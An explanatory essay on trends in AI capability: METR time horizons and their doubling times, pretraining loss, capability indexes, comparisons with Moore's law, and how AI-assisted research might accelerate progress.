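From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, a doubling time of 4.7 months. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. The low end would give a doubling time of 5.6 months and the high end 3.5.

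In 2025, METR first estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an early-2026 update found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were still finding rapid gains but had more trouble measuring them (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

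The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. Anthropic tracks its models with an in-house version of the index. IT之家 reports that scores on this version rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some evidence suggests that companies pay attention to these measures when they set goals. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's time horizons, and that investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of continuing METR's curve. The claim about investors is a journalist's interpretation, and rapidly growing sales would also explain the spending. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated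 AI researcher by March 2028. He did not say that these dates came from a trend line.

Anthropic has committed to having extra security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. It uses the past rate of progress to gauge danger, not to set a target. No AI company has published anything like the chip industry's roadmap, with dates and technical requirements that suppliers and rivals share.

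### Why release dates give a straight line

In METR's 2025 result, the logarithm of the horizon rose in nearly a straight line with release date. This puzzled some readers because the passage of time does not itself improve a model. One reply was that many things that improve models grow over time, including computing power, training data and the efficiency of training methods, so a plot against release date combines their effects. The trend would be mysterious only if release date still predicted the horizon after researchers had accounted for all of these.

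Moore's law has the same feature, since its horizontal axis is also a date. In the discussion of METR's result, one commenter suggested that Moore's law was steadier because money and talent had flowed into the chip industry more evenly than into AI, and because the law was so well known that the industry could aim for it.

The second reason cannot explain why the AI trend was so straight before METR published it. The trend includes models going back to 2019, whose developers could not have been following METR's chart. But they did know of other trends, especially the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

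In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR researcher Joel Becker offers an explanation based on compute. Becker has worked with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin on a simple model in which developers need compute both to train AI systems and to run the experiments that lead to better methods. If compute grows at a steady rate, both sources of progress can grow steadily too, which would explain the straight line in capabilities.

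If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice a year. If the time horizon doubles at the same rate, it will go from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours in 3.8 doublings, or 23 months. If compute growth fell to twofold a year and progress depended entirely on compute, this would take 46 months. Becker thinks it may be too strong to assume that progress depends entirely on compute. Some improvements in method need little compute, and AI systems could add so much research labour that progress would continue at its old pace or even speed up. Becker also suspects that AI will reach remarkable milestones before any slowdown in compute has time to matter.

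In *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that differences in training compute explain 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. This does not explain why compute grew steadily, which could be because investors expected the trend to continue. Becker believes that such expectations influence the goals and forecasts of the major AI companies.

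The trend could also come from how researchers choose problems. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at random, on average once in every ten hours' worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task that takes t hours is e^(−t/10), so its time horizon is 6.9 hours. Researchers who want to improve it will work on the most common mistakes first, because rare ones matter little until the common ones are gone. If each new model makes half as many mistakes per hour as the last, the horizon doubles with every release. Regular releases would then produce a straight line even if nobody was aiming for one.

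Companies choose their release dates, though, which could make the line look straighter than the underlying progress. A developer can hold back a disappointing model until further training has made it competitive, so the weak version never appears as a point below the line.

Becker's comparison of different skills gives some evidence that companies are not pushing only the skills on the famous chart. If they were, other skills should have improved more slowly. Models are much worse at operating a computer by looking at its screen than at writing software, but METR researchers found that the time horizons for the two have grown at very similar rates. Becker tentatively suggests that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, improves all skills together, while later training can add progress in fields that a company selects.

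### How long an unexplained trend should last

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that people who do not understand what is driving a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that someone who encounters a trend at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before it ends.

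In the version Alexander uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of

T ÷ (T + s)

of lasting at least s more. If rapid progress in AI began in 2019, T was 7 in 2026. The chance of at least another seven years is 7/14, or 50%, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Seven years is the median. The average is infinite under this formula, because a few trends would last for an extremely long time.

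The answer depends heavily on which trend the forecaster chooses. Counting only the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years. The rule can also be a poor substitute for knowing the causes. In 2004 the trend in processor clock speeds had lasted 33 years, so the rule would have given about a 6% chance of it ending within two years. It was already ending, and an engineer who knew about leakage currents had good reason to expect that. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, and offers the rule only for cases where nobody understands it.

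Alexander's essay is mainly a reply to people who say that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. That is true but does not tell them when the flattening will happen. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data and attributes the recent rapid growth to adding reasoning to language models. It acknowledges that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a sigmoid. Alexander describes a sigmoid forecast from early 2026 that fell well below the next model's performance. Official forecasts of solar power made the same mistake year after year, predicting that installations would level off while they kept growing. Those forecasts were public, but evidently did not discourage enough builders to stop the growth.

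### When progress left the trend

If an industry keeps to a trend because its engineers know about it, any departures from a well-known trend should be small or brief. Several trends in AI have changed more sharply than that.

The time horizon began to grow faster in 2024. METR's original report already mentioned this possibility, based on only six models, so competition over the published chart cannot have started the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration on three of four measures, at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

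The fourth measure was WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Progress on it continued at its earlier rate. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of this kind. If so, developers' choices about where to direct their effort mattered a great deal, but that is different from an effect of knowing how fast the trend was. Some researchers also expect the faster growth to be temporary. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with the scale of earlier training, and that once it caught up, the long-term trend would have moved forward by less than a year.

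The break in pretraining in 2026 was even sharper. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers measure it by the loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct token (a word or part of a word).

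In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI had been tracking perplexity all along, and many of its researchers worked to improve it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it nevertheless differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Knowing the curve did not prevent this long period of slow progress, and a rapid improvement came even though slow progress was expected.

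Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied its accumulated improvements and used computing power that had become available in the meantime.

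If the catch-up explanation is right, the loss will soon fall more slowly again. From 2022 to late 2026 it fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, well below the recent pace. Pachocki expects more new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent rate and more than a year at the 2022–2026 average.

Part of the break could also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small sample of its own code, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts that it explains the break.

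The broader measures of capability were much steadier during the long plateau in pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed what such curves leave out. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
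| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The o1 and o3 models improved greatly on GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, because their gains came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than either but scored lower. One method took over when another stalled, much as chipmakers added cores when they could no longer raise clock speeds. Developers may have switched because they felt they had to keep up with expectations. But reinforcement learning was also a cheaper way to improve a model at the time, which is enough to explain the switch.

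The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two capability indexes stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output.

Models that companies have not released show a different trend. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is hard to see in the public models alone. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the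 cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version of METR's findings, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

If METR is right, steady growth in compute cannot fully explain progress at Anthropic. Becker had allowed for this possibility by mentioning AI labour.

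The speed-up surprised many people outside the company. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. So the acceleration does not seem to have resulted from a widely shared forecast, although OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying that progress was getting faster.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a similar explanation for the company's recent progress in an interview at the end of November 2026. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he credited recursive self-improvement with faster development and better performance. He also named Google's research investments, computing infrastructure and custom chips as advantages, and said that human oversight would remain essential. His remarks are weaker evidence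 than METR's study of internal data because he is an executive speaking during fierce competition.

Knowing the trends has therefore not held AI progress to their pace. It could still affect progress in future, because some developers now want to use the trends as speed limits. Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. If companies adopted and kept to such limits, they would be using their knowledge of a trend to make it less steep.

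### Progress on real research work

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the famous charts exaggerate how much work AI can do, because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while work inside AI companies is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. It estimates that from March to October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

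Putting these figures into METR's formula, with three and six hours as the typical lengths, gives a time horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, close to the trend on METR's tasks, but both values are far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for a model released in February. The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time would have risen only from about 13 to 17 minutes. This estimate requires extending the curve well beyond the data, but it agrees with Naam's observation that reliable performance has improved much more slowly.

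The trend at 50% success seems to carry over to real research, but at a lower level. A forecast of when AI can work without supervision should use the slower trend. This bears on whether AI can speed up the research that produces these trends.

### Whether faster engineers would speed up the trend

Human engineers, whose brains do not get faster, produced the historical trend known as Moore's law. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if engineers ran on computers and became faster as the hardware improved, nobody should expect the doubling time to stay the same.

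In the simplest version, each doubling takes two years of engineers' thinking time, and each doubling of computer speed makes the engineers think twice as fast. The first doubling then takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. All the doublings together, however many there were, would fit into four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

This cannot literally happen, because physical limits would intervene and some work does not speed up with faster thinking. If one of the two years is spent building and testing equipment, and that work cannot be hurried, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, never falling below one year. The trend therefore becomes at most twice as steep.

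Critics replied that engineers had been using computers to design better computers for decades. Software took over much of chip design in the 1980s. The old trend already included this feedback, so the critics saw no reason why more computer assistance would make it steeper. Chipmakers had also greatly increased the number of researchers, so the historical trend never measured what a fixed group of engineers could do.

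They are right about the starting point, but their conclusion doesn't follow. If tools speed up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Even if computers do their share of the work almost instantly, automating half the work only doubles the overall speed, because people still have to do the other half. Automating 90% makes the work ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Computer assistance could therefore have been part of a steady trend in the past, while people were the bottleneck, and the trend could still steepen sharply once they no longer are.

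AI research has not reached that point. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. At Anthropic, contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before they used AI. Thomas Kwa estimates, in a note summarised in METR's *Notes*, that this makes individual researchers only somewhat more than twice as productive.

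How much AI-assisted engineers speed up a trend also depends on what had set its pace. If an industry follows a shared schedule because its firms need to coordinate, an engineer who finishes a chip design six months early still has to wait for the new memory, lithography machines and factory. AI developers depend less on outside partners for each new model and can gain customers by releasing it early, so AI-assisted engineers should speed up models before they speed up chips. In hardware, the first sign might be larger improvements on Nvidia's existing yearly release dates, which would move only when suppliers could go faster too.
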